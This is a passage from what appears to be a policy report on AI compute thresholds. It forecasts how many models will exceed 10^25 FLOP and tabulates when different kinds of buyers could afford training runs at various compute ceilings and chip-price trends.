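| 2021 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | no count | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 (forecast) | no forecast | 77 | 24 | 2 |
| 2028 (forecast) | no forecast | 165 | 81 | 27 |

The forecast combines growth in the total computing power available for AI with how developers have divided it between large and small models. Its 90% interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their intervals contained every actual count, but this is a weak test because they had fitted part of the model to data from those years.

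Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP up to the middle of 2025, made by 12 organizations. Seven of the organizations are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai), and the other two are Mistral in France and Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. The four models from 2023 are probably GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, which would mean the number of developers rose from three to twelve in about a year and a half.

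The list is approximate. Epoch AI estimated the compute of many models from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and couldn't rule out that another 22 models belong on the list.

If developers continued to average 2.75 models each, the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 would come from 28 developers, and 165 models would come from 60. These developer counts are probably too high, because the leading companies keep adding models.

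Counts of models trained with far less compute than the largest runs miss many developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 of them met the database's criteria. Many more organizations have therefore probably trained models above 10^24 FLOP than the database shows. Projects above that level include public or publicly supported ones such as Apertus, Solar Open and A.X K1, all of which exceeded the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

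These forecasts describe a world without a cap, where spending matters more than chip prices. Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 (about 60 to 500 across its scenarios). It assumes that price-performance grows by 30% a year, but this has little effect on the result. Hardware and training time are uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, whereas investment in the largest run is uncertain by a factor of about 300. Under a cap, the number of new developers at the ceiling would depend on what smaller buyers can spend and on the access effect described by Pilz and colleagues.

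### When each buyer could afford a run

The next table assumes that a buyer can afford a run when the final run costs no more than 30% of the budget for the whole project. The 30% is based on figures from Cottier and colleagues. If 65% of the budget goes to compute and the project uses 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, the final run takes up 65% / 2.2, or about 30%, of the budget. At today's prices, a whole project then costs $6.3 million at 10^24 FLOP, $63 million at 10^25, $630 million at 10^26 and $6.3 billion at 10^27.

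The budgets are round numbers for one model project:

- **University:** $4 million, about the size of Cape Town's grant.
- **Start-up:** $20 million, within the range estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V3 with its experiments and salaries.
- **National programme:** $100 million, about the cost of Spain's 1HealthAI and twice the limit in the Brazil and Mexico study.
- **Large firm:** $1 billion. The leading AI companies can spend more. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost almost $900 million for the final run alone in the reference case.

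All buyers rent H100-equivalents at the reference price and reach 40% utilization. The waiting times use the earlier projection formula, count from 2026, and are rounded to whole years. The 6% rows assume that chips improve as slowly as they did from early 2023 to mid-2024. The premium rows instead assume that a restricted buyer pays three times the normal price and that its chips improve by 49% a year.

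| Ceiling (FLOP) | Price trend | University | Start-up | National programme | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 49% a year | 2027 | now | now | now |
| 10^24 | 6% a year | 2034 | now | now | now |
| 10^24 | 49%, threefold premium | 2030 | now | now | now |
| 10^25 | 49% a year | 2033 | 2029 | now | now |
| 10^25 | 6% a year | 2073 | 2046 | now | now |
| 10^25 | 49%, threefold premium | 2036 | 2032 | 2028 | now |
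| 10^26 | 49% a year | 2039 | 2035 | 2031 | now |
| 10^26 | 6% a year | after 2100 | 2085 | 2058 | now |
| 10^26 | 49%, threefold premium | 2041 | 2037 | 2033 | 2028 |
| 10^27 | 49% a year | 2044 | 2040 | 2036 | 2031 |
| 10^27 | 6% a year | after 2100 | after 2100 | 2097 | 2058 |
| 10^27 | 49%, threefold premium | 2047 | 2043 | 2039 | 2033 |

At 10^24 FLOP, slower progress or a threefold premium would keep out only the university, and only until 2034 at the latest. At 10^25, slower progress would keep start-ups out until the 2040s but would not affect national programmes, which can already pay. The price trend matters most to governments at 10^26 and 10^27, where slowing progress from 49% to 6% a year would delay a national programme by 27 and 61 years respectively.

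A threefold premium delays a buyer by 2.8 years, far less than slower progress does at the higher ceilings. If a restricted buyer faced both, the premium would add about 19 years to the wait, because the price of its chips would take that long to fall by two-thirds.

The rule assumes that a smaller buyer hires a smaller team. This is plausible for a late entrant that copies published methods, but not for one that has to solve new problems. If a buyer could spend its whole budget on the final run, every date in the 49% rows would be three years earlier. Low utilization would matter most if progress slowed. At 6% a year, a team with 20% utilization would wait 12 years longer than one with 40%.

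Programmes that insist on owning their machines face a different calculation, and 59% of the projects that CNAS tracks involve infrastructure. Suppose a national programme spends $65 million of its $100 million budget on GPUs. It could buy enough now to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a year, but would have to wait almost two years to buy enough to complete the same run in 90 days. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the wait is four years if the run takes a year and more than seven if it takes 90 days.

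Governments can also shorten the wait by spending more. A national programme with $1 billion, like the large firm in the table, could afford 10^26 FLOP today. The UAE, Japan and Saudi Arabia have announced far larger sums, so at 10^26 they are more likely to be limited by access to chips and power than by money.
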